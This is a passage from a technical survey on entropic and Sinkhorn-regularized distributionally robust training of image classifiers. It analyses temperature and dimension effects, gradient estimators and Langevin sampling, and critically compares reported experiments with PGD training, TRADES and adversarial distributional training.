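Suppose ν is a probability distribution. The soft value $T\log\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{h/T}]$ lies between the average of h and its maximum. For any level m it also satisfies

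$$T\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{h/T}\big] \;\ge\; m + T\log\nu(h\ge m),$$

because the points where h is at least m contribute at least $\nu(h\ge m)\,e^{m/T}$ to the average exponential. If ν gives those points any probability at all, the last term vanishes as T goes to zero. The soft value then rises to the highest level that ν can reach.

For a fixed λ, T goes to zero as η does, and the Sinkhorn dual becomes the Wasserstein dual, provided ν covers the whole space. *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (Le, 2025) proves that the gradients used in training converge to subgradients of the unregularized objective.

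The term $T\log\nu(h\ge m)$ also shows how the approximation can fail. When only a tiny share of the perturbations is harmful, the logarithm is a large negative number, so $T$ has to be small enough to keep the product close to zero.

### Continuous and discrete worst cases

The worst-case distribution in the Sinkhorn ball is the average of the $\gamma_i^*$, and its support includes all of ν's. With a Gaussian reference, every possible input has positive density, while a Wasserstein ball around n training examples has a worst-case distribution supported on at most n + 1 points. Wang, Gao and Xie plotted both distributions for a regression problem with matching dual multipliers, and the Wasserstein points lay at the peaks of the Sinkhorn density.

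The continuous worst case under entropic regularization may be an advantage, because real data often come from a continuous distribution and a worst case made of isolated points may protect against the wrong shifts. This argument is reasonable for natural changes in the data, such as a new camera, but weak for adversarial attacks. The discrete worst case is a better description of an attacker, who needs only one perturbation that fools the network.

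### A reference measure for each example

Wang, Gao and Xie's theorem assumes that, for almost every training example, ν gives probability zero to destinations with infinite cost. The derivations of PGD training and TRADES use infinite costs to keep the perturbed input in its ball and to fix the label and the reference copy. These infinite costs violate the assumption if all examples share one ν.

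For a hard ball, ν would have to be supported inside the ball around every training image, which is impossible if two images differ by more than 2ε in some pixel. If ν is uniform over all possible images, the ball around one CIFAR-10 image has probability of about $e^{-8500}$, and the transport cost is infinite for nearly all images. The dual formula would still make sense, because the size of the ball only adds the term $T\log\nu(B_\varepsilon(x))$, which doesn't depend on the network.

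The second copy causes a worse problem because it must match the original image exactly, which has probability zero under a continuous ν. $Z_i$ is then zero and no plan has a finite Sinkhorn cost, so the ball is empty for every budget.

One of Wang, Gao and Xie's examples has the same defect. It is a linear regression in which changing the response has infinite cost and the reference measure is ordinary volume, so almost every destination has infinite cost. Fixing the response separately for each data point still gives the formula they print. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024), they acknowledge that their Sinkhorn theorem doesn't cover the hard ball, because the ball's cost isn't finite.

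This can be fixed by giving each example its own reference measure $\nu_i$. In ordinary optimal transport, both distributions are known, so their product can serve as the reference without ruling out any coupling. Azizian and colleagues explain that this product isn't available in robust optimization, because the adversary chooses the second distribution. They instead allow any reference coupling whose first component follows the data distribution, which amounts to choosing a $\nu_i$ for every example. Their duality theorem still assumes a continuous, finite cost.

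For adversarial training, let $\nu_i$ be uniform on $B_\varepsilon(x_i)$, with the label and the reference copy fixed. The adversary's problem for example i, in penalized form, is

$$\max_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\gamma}\big[g(x',x_i,y_i)\big] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\nu_i).$$

A distribution that puts mass outside the ball has infinite divergence from $\nu_i$, so the reference measure keeps perturbations inside it. The objective therefore needs no transport cost or λ, and T is set directly. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) prove the duality for this form and show that its value converges to the PGD training loss as T goes to zero. Their loss depends only on the perturbed point, but for a finite training set, step 3 above works for each example separately, so g can also depend on the clean input.

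Finite transport costs lead to the same kind of objective. The factor $e^{-c(z_i,z')/\eta}$ in the Sinkhorn dual combines with ν to give the noise distribution $K_i$, which is different for each example. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, writes the penalized objective in this way, as a soft maximum over Gaussian noise:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T\log\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\mathcal N(x_i,\,\eta I)}\big[e^{\ell(z')/T}\big].$$

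Choosing a transport cost and a shared reference therefore amounts to choosing a type of noise. *Entropy-regularized Wasserstein distributionally robust shape and topology optimization* (2022) compares the reference coupling to a prior. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) warns that this choice is "not neutral" and biases the robust objective.

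### Entropic PGD training and TRADES

With the uniform reference and the original PGD risk, the entropic loss for one example is

$$T\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U(B_\varepsilon(x))}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)}{T}\Big)\Big] = T\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U(B_\varepsilon(x))}\big[p_y(x')^{-1/T}\big],$$

where U denotes the uniform distribution. At T = 1 this is the logarithm of the average of $1/p_y(x')$ over the ball. For TRADES, the clean cross-entropy is the same for every perturbation and comes out of the average:

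$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + T\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U(B_\varepsilon(x))}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))}{T}\Big)\Big].$$

PGD training takes its gradient at a single perturbed image, while the entropic version averages the gradients of the risk over the whole ball, weighting each perturbation in proportion to $e^{g/T}$. As T goes to zero, the entropic losses become the standard ones.

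The weight β in TRADES now also multiplies the divergence inside the exponential, so β = 6 gives the same distribution of perturbations as β = 1 at a sixth of the temperature. The confidence factor in the modified MART acts in the same way. It is small for confident correct predictions, so their effective temperature is high and their perturbations stay close to uniform. For example, a factor of 0.05 raises the temperature twentyfold.

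Unlike the ordinary PGD loss, the entropic loss also depends on how much of the ball contains harmful perturbations. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 in most of the ball and 0.01 in a small pocket. The largest cross-entropy is 4.61 no matter how small the pocket is.

| Share of the ball in the pocket | Average loss | Entropic loss, T = 1 | Entropic loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
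| 1% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 4.14 |
| One millionth | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.22 |

At T = 1, the smaller pocket has almost no effect on the loss, so training does almost nothing to remove it. An attacker who finds it will still fool the network.

KL is one of several possible penalties. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) compare five divergences on a one-dimensional loss with many local maxima. With KL, a high temperature gave an almost uniform distribution, and a low temperature concentrated it near the worst point. A quadratic penalty behaved similarly but set the density to exactly zero wherever the loss was below a threshold. ARMOR's α-divergence does the same to whole examples. Capping the density at 1/α times the uniform density gives the average loss over the worst share α of the ball, which approaches the maximum only as α goes to zero. They recommend the KL or the quadratic penalty.

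### Temperature and dimension

A linear loss shows how far the soft value can fall below the maximum. Let $u_j$ be the change in pixel j divided by ε, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and suppose the perturbation raises the loss by $\sum_j a_j u_j$ with every $a_j$ positive. The maximum rise is $\sum_j a_j$. Under the uniform reference the pixels are independent, so the average exponential is a product with one factor per pixel, and the soft value is

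$$T\sum_j\log\frac{\sinh(a_j/T)}{a_j/T}.$$

With one pixel and a = 3, this is 1.21 at T = 1 and 2.59 at T = 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has almost the same maximum, 3.07, if each of its 3,072 pixel values can add at most 0.001. The "average push" in the table is the mean of $u_j$ under the worst-case distribution, which would be 100% for the exact worst perturbation.

| Temperature T | One pixel: soft value | One pixel: average push | 3,072 pixels: soft value | 3,072 pixels: average push |
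|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 67% | 0.0005 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 97% | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 99.7% | 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 2.99 | 99.97% | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | nearly 100% | 2.15 | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 3.00 | nearly 100% | 2.91 | 99% |

The ratio of the soft value to the maximum depends only on $a_j/T$, the rise that one pixel can cause divided by the temperature. So if the same total rise is spread over a thousand times as many pixels, the temperature must be a thousand times lower to give the same ratio. To reach 90% of the maximum, $T$ must be about 0.07 with one pixel and 0.00002 with 3,072.

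Harmful perturbations take up very little of the ball. A uniformly random perturbation pushes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so the effects mostly cancel. In the 3,072-pixel example, the change in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the maximum is 96 standard deviations above the mean. Perturbations that raise the loss by at least half the maximum make up less than one part in $10^{545}$ of the ball. Only a very low temperature gives them enough weight to offset their small volume.

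The usable temperature depends on how many pixels share the attack. If 30 pixels could each add 0.1 to the loss and the rest had no effect, the soft value at T = 0.1 would be 0.48 out of a possible 3, about the same ratio as the full image gives at T = 0.001. A higher temperature therefore works for networks whose loss depends mainly on a few pixels or directions.

For a smooth loss and a small radius, Wang, Gao and Xie's 2024 paper derives what the entropic loss penalizes. If T shrinks faster than ε, the loss exceeds the clean loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient, just as the exact maximum does. If T shrinks more slowly than ε, the excess is about

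$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}_b\big[\langle\nabla\ell,\,b\rangle\big],$$

where b is a uniformly random point of the unit ball. In the maximum norm this equals $\varepsilon^2\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2/(6T)$. Between these two cases, when ε/T approaches a constant, the penalty interpolates between them.

These limits hold for a fixed number of pixels, and for images the ratio ε/T alone may not show which one applies. At a radius of 8 brightness levels and T = 0.001, the soft value in the table is only 16% of the maximum and close to the 0.51 that the variance formula gives, even though ε/T is 31, which looks large enough for the low-temperature case.

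Azizian and colleagues bound how far the entropic objective can fall below the Wasserstein objective when the cost is finite. If the loss and the cost have bounded slopes and the space is compact and convex, the shortfall is at most of order $d\,T\log(1/T)$, where d is the number of dimensions. The theorem doesn't apply to the hard ball, but in the linear example the shortfall at low temperatures is about $T\sum_j\log(2a_j/T)$. This shortfall also grows in proportion to the number of pixels when each pixel can add the same amount to the loss.

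### What this means for images

At an ordinary temperature such as 1, entropic PGD training on images would be close to training with random noise. If the network's loss is roughly linear over the ball, the adversarial part of the objective almost disappears. The objective may be smoother and easier to optimize, but minimizing it no longer does much to make the network robust to the perturbations that PGD or AutoAttack would find.

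Lowering the temperature restores that reason but makes the average exponential hard to estimate. The soft value computed from a set of random perturbations can't exceed the highest loss among them. With 128 uniform draws in the 3,072-pixel example, the highest loss is typically about 0.08, so the estimate at T = 0.001 would be at most 0.08 instead of 0.50. Entropic regularization removes the maximization from the formula, but finding the rare harmful perturbations still takes a search guided by gradients. Wang's 2025 sampler, for example, adds noise to each gradient step.

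A soft transport penalty doesn't weaken the perturbation the way a hard ball does. If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, the reference measure is ordinary volume and the loss is linear with gradient a, then $\gamma_i^*$ is a Gaussian centred at $x_i + a/\lambda$ with variance η in each pixel. This centre maximizes the loss minus λ times the cost at every temperature and in any number of dimensions. The result is consistent with Wang, Gao and Xie's closed form for linear losses, where the worst-case loss is the same as in the Wasserstein ball apart from a constant adjustment to the budget.

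In the 3,072-pixel example, the centre of the Gaussian can move by ε in every pixel under this penalty, which raises the expected loss by the full 3.07. The uniform reference on the ball gives an expected rise of 0.96 at T = 0.001. But the Gaussian extends beyond the perturbation ball. With η = 0.001, again a temperature of about 0.001, roughly half the pixels end up more than ε from their original values. Truncating the distribution to the ball would bring back the problem of having little volume near the corners.

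Suppose the reference $\nu_i$ instead sets each pixel's change to +ε or −ε with equal probability. The soft value at T = 0.001 then also rises, from 0.50 to 1.33, because all the reference probability is at the corners of the ball, where a linear loss has its maximum. For other losses, the soft value would approach the highest loss at a corner as T goes to zero, which may be lower than the maximum over the ball.

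One could also centre the reference distribution on the point that PGD finds. If the reference were narrow enough, the soft value would be close to PGD's at any temperature, but the result would be PGD training with a little noise added to the attack. Other methods replace the fixed reference with a learned one by training a second network to produce the perturbation distribution.

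## How is the Sinkhorn objective solved, and what have its tests shown?

The entropic objective replaces the maximum over perturbations with the logarithm of an average over infinitely many perturbations. Estimating that average from a few random perturbations gives a biased gradient. Researchers have dealt with the bias by combining estimates of different sizes, by adding a variable for each training example, and by sampling the worst-case distribution directly. In their tests, the resulting classifiers resisted perturbations better than classifiers trained ordinarily or with other distributionally robust methods. None of these tests compared against PGD training or TRADES, or used AutoAttack, so they don't show a gain over adversarial training.

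### Why a few samples bias the gradient

With the dual price λ fixed, the loss for example i is

$$T\log\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim K_i}\big[e^{\ell_\theta(z')/T}\big],$$

where $K_i$ is the noise distribution around the example. The gradient of this loss weights each noisy copy in proportion to $e^{\ell/T}$.

Stochastic gradient descent relies on the gradient from a random batch being right on average. That fails here because the logarithm is concave, so the average logarithm of a noisy estimate is lower than the logarithm of the true mean. Suppose half of an image's noisy copies have a loss of 0, the other half have a loss of 3, and T = 1. The estimated loss then depends on how many copies go into each estimate:

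| Copies per estimate | Average estimated loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 2.19 |
| 8 | 2.29 |
| Exact value | 2.36 |

With a single noisy copy of each input, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the plain loss on that copy. The method then reduces to ordinary training on noisy inputs, with no adversary.

### Stochastic mirror descent with a multilevel estimate

Wang, Gao and Xie minimize the objective by stochastic mirror descent, which generalizes stochastic gradient descent by allowing a non-Euclidean distance to control the steps. The simplest gradient estimate uses $2^L$ noisy copies and has a bias that shrinks like $2^{-L}$. With this estimate, getting within δ of the best objective value takes on the order of $\delta^{-3}$ samples.

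Their multilevel estimate is cheaper:

1. Choose a level ℓ between 0 and L at random, with probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$.
2. Draw $2^\ell$ noisy copies of one example and compute the gradient of the loss estimated from all of them.
3. If ℓ is above 0, split the copies into two halves and subtract the average of the two gradients that the halves give.
4. Divide the result by the probability of choosing ℓ.

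On average, the corrections from all levels add up to the gradient from $2^L$ copies. The losses in the table add up in the same way: 1.50 + 0.43 + 0.26 + 0.10 = 2.29. Large batches are rare, so with L = 8 the estimate has the bias of 256 copies but uses only about 4.5 on average. The total number of samples falls to about $\delta^{-2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for ordinary training with a convex loss.

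Letting the level grow without limit would remove the bias, but the variance could be infinite. In regression tests, Wang, Gao and Xie found that these unbiased estimates made the optimization oscillate.

Their guarantee assumes that the loss is bounded and convex in θ, which rules out neural networks. The rate also describes how computation grows as δ shrinks at a fixed temperature, and low temperatures can make the problem much harder. In the earlier example of a harmful pocket filling one millionth of the perturbation ball, the entropic loss at T = 0.1 was 3.22. An estimate from 256 copies averages only 0.11, because fewer than 3 in 10,000 such batches contain a copy from the pocket. Raising L to 20 would reduce the bias to that of about a million copies, but each estimate would still use only about ten copies on average. Roughly one estimate in 100,000 would include a copy from the pocket,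 and the resulting gradient might then be multiplied by as much as two million, so much of the bias would become variance.

Enforcing a budget also requires finding λ. Wang, Gao and Xie solve the training problem at two values of λ, compare the objectives, discard a third of the search interval and repeat. Narrowing the range they used in their smaller problems, 0.5 to 50, to a width of 0.1 would take 16 rounds, which means solving the training problem 32 times. They avoid updating λ and θ together because the gradient in λ becomes unstable when λ is small. For image classification, they fix λ and tune it as a hyperparameter.

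### A separate variable for each training example

Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove the logarithm by adding a variable a. Write h for the loss at a perturbed point minus λ times its transport cost. For the standard KL penalty, their formulation uses the identity

$$T\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/T}\big] = \min_a\Big\{a + T\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(h-a)/T}\big] - T\Big\}.$$

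For a fixed $a$, the right-hand side contains only a plain expectation, so even one random copy gives an unbiased gradient. The best $a$ equals the soft value on the left. It differs between examples and changes as the network learns, so the method updates an example's $a_i$ in an inner loop before each network update.

The difficulty now is keeping $a_i$ accurate. If it is too low by T, every weight on that example's gradient is 2.7 times too large. At T = 0.001, an $a_i$ that is too low by 0.01 would make the weights about 22,000 times too large. Using the same few copies in both loops doesn't help, because solving for the best $a_i$ on those copies gives the original biased estimate again.

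Yang and colleagues also allow penalties other than KL, and their guarantee doesn't require a convex or bounded loss. The method needs on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ outer gradient evaluations to bring the gradient's size below δ. This count excludes the inner loop, whose batch size grows in proportion to the number of outer steps in their analysis. The proof also assumes that the slope of the function replacing the exponential changes at a bounded rate. They list KL as an example, but the exponential violates this condition unless its argument is bounded above. The quadratic χ² penalty, which they use in their main experiments, satisfies it.

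Those experiments are far from the setting the theory assumes. For the image data, Yang and colleagues describe generating one noisy copy per training example and taking eight inner steps. With one copy, the exact solution is $a_i = h$, which gives the copy weight 1, so the method reduces to training on noisy inputs.

The inner loop may stop before it reaches that solution. With the published settings for CIFAR-10, eight steps on the same copy close only about 40% of the gap between $a_i$ and h. The χ² weight is

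$$\max\Big(1 + \frac{h-a_i}{2T},\,0\Big),$$

so an example whose loss is high compared with its current $a_i$ counts for more. This reweights training examples, somewhat as ARMOR does, whereas the exact Sinkhorn objective leaves their total weights equal. Any benefit could therefore come from the noise or the unfinished inner loop, and comparing the method with ordinary training on the same noise would help separate the two.

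### Sampling the worst-case distribution

Wang instead draws perturbations from the worst-case distribution $\gamma_i^*$ and trains on them. Their gradients need no weights, so the method avoids estimating the average inside the logarithm. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost, the sampler repeats

$$z^{t+1} = z^t + s\Big(\frac{\nabla_z\ell(z^t)}{\lambda} - (z^t-x_i)\Big) + \sqrt{2s\eta}\;\xi^t,$$

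where s is the step size and $\xi^t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient raises the loss, the second term pulls the point back towards the original image, and the noise spreads the samples out. This is Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. Setting η to zero gives gradient ascent on the fixed-λ objective of Sinha and colleagues.

Wang describes the training problem as minimizing the expected loss under $\gamma_i^*$. The full gradient of this expected loss includes a term for how $\gamma_i^*$ changes as the network changes. The algorithm omits this term, so its gradient is correct for the penalized Sinkhorn objective but not for the problem as Wang states it.

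A simple version of the algorithm runs the sampler for many steps before each update of the network. It needs about $\varrho^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to bring the gradient's typical size down to at most $\varrho$. A faster version stores a perturbed copy of every training image and moves it by one step whenever the image appears in a batch. The introduction gives an iteration count of order $\varrho^{-4}$ for this version, but the theorem's settings require on the order of $\varrho^{-6}$ iterations multiplied by the ratio of training images to batch size. For 50,000 images and a batch of 128, that ratio is about 391. The theorem also assumes infinitely many perturbed copies of each image, whereas the experiments use finitely many.

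The gradient is still biased if the sampler hasn't converged, which is more likely at low temperatures. If the loss can vary by at most B, Wang's bound on the number of sampling steps grows roughly like $e^{12B/T}$. With B = 3 and T = 2, the temperature in the paper's example images, this factor is already 66 million. The bound may be far too high, but it can't show that sampling is practical at the temperatures of 0.001 or below that the linear image example required. Sampling is much easier at the large values of λ for which Sinha and colleagues proved their guarantee, but ordinary gradient ascent already solves the Wasserstein problem there.

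*Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses the Sinkhorn formulation to define and generate outliers in a model's latent space. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) limits the adversary with a debiased Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts each distribution's regularized distance to itself. The original distribution then has zero divergence from itself, so the neighbourhood always includes it.

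### Cost compared with a ten-step PGD attack

One can compare the computation these methods need on a neural network by counting pairs of forward and backward passes per training image. Ten-step PGD training needs eleven, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. The multilevel estimate with L = 8 needs about 4.5 on average. Nested training with one noisy copy needs about one, because its inner steps change only the number $a_i$ and can reuse the copy's loss. The faster Langevin method also needs about one per stored copy, since the same backward pass can give the gradients for both the image and the weights.

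The methods that need less compute also search less. Random copies almost never include the rare harmful perturbations that PGD searches for, and the Langevin method moves a stored copy only one step each time its image appears.

Wang, Gao and Xie measured run times for linear classifiers on a laptop. Their Wasserstein baseline finds perturbations with 15 steps of gradient ascent. The table also includes an estimate of its run time with ten steps, which assumes that the time beyond ordinary training is proportional to the number of steps. Both robust methods use the squared Euclidean cost, and all times are in seconds.

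| Dataset | Ordinary training | Sinkhorn | Wasserstein, 15 steps | Wasserstein, 10 steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 47.3 | 53.0 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.6 | 106.6 | 128.2 | 91 |
| STL-10 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.5 | 197.6 | 347.2 | 247 |

Sinkhorn training was faster than the 15-step baseline on all four datasets, but it would probably be slower than a ten-step baseline on three of them. These results may not hold for deep networks, where passes through the network take up most of the time.

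### Linear classifiers on image features

The classification test of Wang, Gao and Xie used the same four datasets. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet turned each image into 512 features, and they trained only a linear classifier on top. The attacks changed the features directly, so the results don't measure robustness to pixel changes. They used a 15-step projected gradient attack with a radius of up to 1, measured by the sum of absolute changes or Euclidean distance, and also added random noise.

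Wang, Gao and Xie compared Sinkhorn classifiers with ordinary training, a KL-based robust objective, and Wasserstein objectives with two transport costs. They plot the results as curves and report that error rates rose more slowly for the Sinkhorn classifiers under every type of perturbation. The Wasserstein objectives are the closest baselines to adversarial training, but they penalize distance instead of enforcing a fixed radius. Wang, Gao and Xie describe the solutions they found for these objectives as unsatisfactory, so the Sinkhorn classifiers' advantage over them may be due more to the optimizer than to the objective.

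A linear classifier would have allowed a stronger test. One can calculate its robust accuracy exactly, without AutoAttack or any other search. Under a Euclidean attack, for example, a wrong class k can overtake the correct class y only if the radius is at least

$$\frac{Z_y-Z_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2},$$

where Z denotes the scores and w the weight vectors.

Exact adversarial training is also possible when the radius limits the sum of absolute changes to the features. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is convex in the features, so its maximum over the allowed set is at a corner. Each corner changes a single feature by the full radius, up or down, so there are only 1,024 points to check. Comparing against this baseline would have shown whether the Sinkhorn objective improves on exact worst-case training or only on training that searches imperfectly for the worst case.

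### Attacks computed before training

Yang and colleagues tested logistic regression on CIFAR-10, using 250 features per image from a pretrained ResNet-50, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They compared their method with ordinary training and with an f-divergence objective, which only reweights the training examples. The table gives some of the accuracies on 1,000 test examples. Radii are in the maximum norm unless otherwise noted in the table.

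| Classifier and attack | Radius | Sinkhorn | f-divergence | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no attack | 0 | 76.7% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Logistic, one-step | 0.02 | 73.2% | 63.4% | 52.3% |
| Logistic, 20-step PGD | 0.05 | 75.2% | 71.5% | 61.7% |
| Logistic, 20-step PGD | 0.35 | 58.8% | 27.0% | 9.5% |
| LeNet, no attack | 0 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| LeNet, one-step | 0.3 | 89.5% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
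| LeNet, 30-step PGD | 0.35 | 83.5% | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| LeNet, 30-step PGD | 0.1, Euclidean | 85.4% | 81.6% | 58.8% |
| LeNet, 30-step PGD with momentum | 0.4 | 72.1% | 50.6% | 16.3% |

The seemingly large gains were measured against attacks that didn't target the trained classifiers. Yang and colleagues computed every perturbation from the model's random starting weights so that all methods would face the same test examples. A real attacker would use gradients from the trained classifier or from another trained model. Perturbations computed from random weights may act more like noise, and the Sinkhorn method had trained on noisy inputs.

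The scores show that the attacks were weak. Ordinary logistic regression was more accurate under 20-step PGD at radius 0.05 than under the one-step attack at radius 0.02. The ordinary LeNet still classified 73.0% of the digits correctly under a one-step attack with a nominal radius of 0.3, whereas a similar attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network to 6.4%. Scaling may explain part of that difference, because Yang and colleagues normalized the pixels to run from −1 to 1. If they applied the radius after normalization, it was equivalent to 0.15 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

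The Euclidean attack on LeNet gave even stranger results. A total change of 0.1, spread over the 3,072 values of each resized image, is tiny, yet the ordinary network's accuracy is 37 points lower than without an attack. Quadrupling the size of the change lowers accuracy by only another 0.3 points. The attack can't plausibly explain the initial drop, so these scores may come from different training runs or test images. If so, the Sinkhorn method would have had most of its 27-point lead in that row even without an attack.

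The method was also sensitive to its settings. When Yang and colleagues varied the regularization strength in further tests of logistic regression, training failed at 0.01 and at 10, with accuracies of 8.8% and 0% under the one-step attack. Accuracy was 71.3% when they measured the transport cost by the maximum norm, 68.9% with the squared Euclidean distance, and 56.4% with the sum of absolute changes. Training converged more slowly with the KL penalty than with χ².

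### Langevin training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang's experiment is closer to adversarial training because it trained small convolutional networks on images and attacked them in pixel space. The only baseline was Wasserstein robust training, in a set-up modelled on that of Sinha and colleagues. The projected gradient attack was limited to a Euclidean radius, expressed as a fraction of the test images' average Euclidean norm.

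Wang's plots show that the Sinkhorn networks made fewer errors than the baseline at every attack strength on MNIST. An entropy weight of η = 0.1 worked best against small perturbations and η = 1 against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, η = 0.01 improved on the baseline, but with η = 1 clean accuracy fell to 10%, no better than random guessing among ten classes.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise explains the collapse. Where the loss is nearly flat, the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of √η to each pixel. At η = 1, the standard deviation equals the full brightness range, so hardly anything of the image remains. Even at η = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation radius.

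Noise of this size is hard to reconcile with the reported limit on perturbations. Wang reports tuning both methods so that the distance between an image and its perturbed copy stayed within 4% of the average image length. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, its length is at most 28 and the limit is at most 1.1. At η = 0.1, the noise alone has a typical length of 8.9. The reported limit may therefore exclude the noise, or the code may have scaled the noise down. The limit and the noise would be compatible if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 would then be barely visible and couldn't explain why training on CIFAR-10 collapsed.

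## Do learned or sampled perturbation distributions train more robust networks?

The Sinkhorn tests left out the obvious competitors, PGD training and TRADES. Other groups have made that comparison with a simpler method that keeps the hard perturbation ball and trains against a distribution of perturbations inside it. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) learned the distribution by gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, this gained about two points of robust accuracy over PGD training, but less than one point over a better-tuned version of it. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) drew perturbations with noisy gradient steps and reported similar gains. Both methods still search for harmful perturbations much as PGD does, so it is hard to tell how much the distribution itself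 contributes.

### The inner problem of adversarial distributional training

Dong and colleagues were concerned that a network trained against one attack may resist only that attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with one-step attacks, had 79.9% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.1% under 20-step PGD. Their method, adversarial distributional training (ADT), gives each training image its own distribution $\gamma_i$ over the perturbation ball:

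$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\gamma_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\gamma_i}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y_i)\big] + T\,H(\gamma_i)\Big\}, \qquad H(\gamma) = -\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\gamma}\big[\log\gamma(x')\big].$$

The entropy H is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and ADT would become PGD training.

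If $\gamma_i$ can be any distribution on the ball, this is the entropic loss of the earlier sections in different notation. Let V be the volume of the ball and U the uniform distribution on it. Since the density of U is 1/V, $H(\gamma) = \log V - \mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,U)$, and the inner maximum is

$$T\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y_i)}{T}\Big)\Big] + T\log V.$$

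The last term doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't change any gradient. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness levels, log V is about −8,500, so at T = 0.01 the term lowers the objective by about 85.

Unrestricted ADT is therefore the same training problem as the regularized ∞-Wasserstein objective that Wang, Gao and Xie published four years later. ADT finds a distribution for each input, and this is equivalent to modelling a change in the data distribution, although Dong and colleagues cite it as the reason ADT is "essentially different" from distributionally robust optimization. Drawing a training image and then a perturbed copy from its $\gamma_i$ produces a new data distribution in which no image has moved further than ε. Conversely, any transport plan within that limit defines a $\gamma_i$ for every image. ADT does differ from robust objectives with an average budget, because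 its inner problem treats each image separately.

### Three ways to represent the distribution

In practice, Dong and colleagues restrict the distribution to one of three families:

- **Per-image Gaussian.** Each pixel has a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. The perturbation is $\varepsilon\tanh(\mu + \sigma r)$ with standard Gaussian noise r, and the tanh function keeps it inside the ball. For every image, the algorithm takes seven gradient steps on μ and σ, averaging the gradient over five random draws at each step.
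- **Gaussian generator.** A second neural network reads the image and outputs μ and σ, which avoids fitting them afresh for every image.
- **Free-form generator.** The second network reads the image and a vector of random numbers and outputs a perturbation. This distribution has no usable formula for its density, so training maximizes a lower bound on the entropy.

After fitting the distribution, the algorithm holds it fixed and updates the classifier on perturbations drawn from it. Danskin's theorem doesn't cover this step directly, because the set of all distributions on the ball may not be compact in the required sense. Dong and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for densities that are bounded and can't change arbitrarily fast, and show the Gaussian families meet these conditions.

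A restricted family falls short of the entropic maximum by T times the KL divergence from its best member to the ideal distribution. Both Gaussian families perturb each pixel independently, so neither can represent a choice between two separate harmful patterns that each involve many pixels.

Dong and colleagues set T = 0.01, which seems too high for images. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 pixel values, the ideal distribution at this temperature raises the loss by only 0.10 on average, out of a possible 3.07. Yet the distributions they learned attacked networks about as effectively as PGD. One possible explanation is that the code averages the entropy over pixels, whereas the published formula sums it. The effective temperature would then be about 0.000003, and the ideal distribution in the linear example would lie close to the worst perturbation. The mismatch would also be smaller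 if the network's loss depended mainly on a few pixels.

### ADT against PGD training and TRADES

The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a 28-layer WideResNet and a radius of 8 brightness levels. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstands all the gradient-based attacks, including PGD on a margin loss and an attack on the network's internal features.

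| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | SPSA | All gradient-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.9% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 48.3% |
| ADT, per-image Gaussian | 86.9% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| ADT, Gaussian generator | 87.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| ADT, free-form generator | 88.0% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 55.7% | 49.8% |

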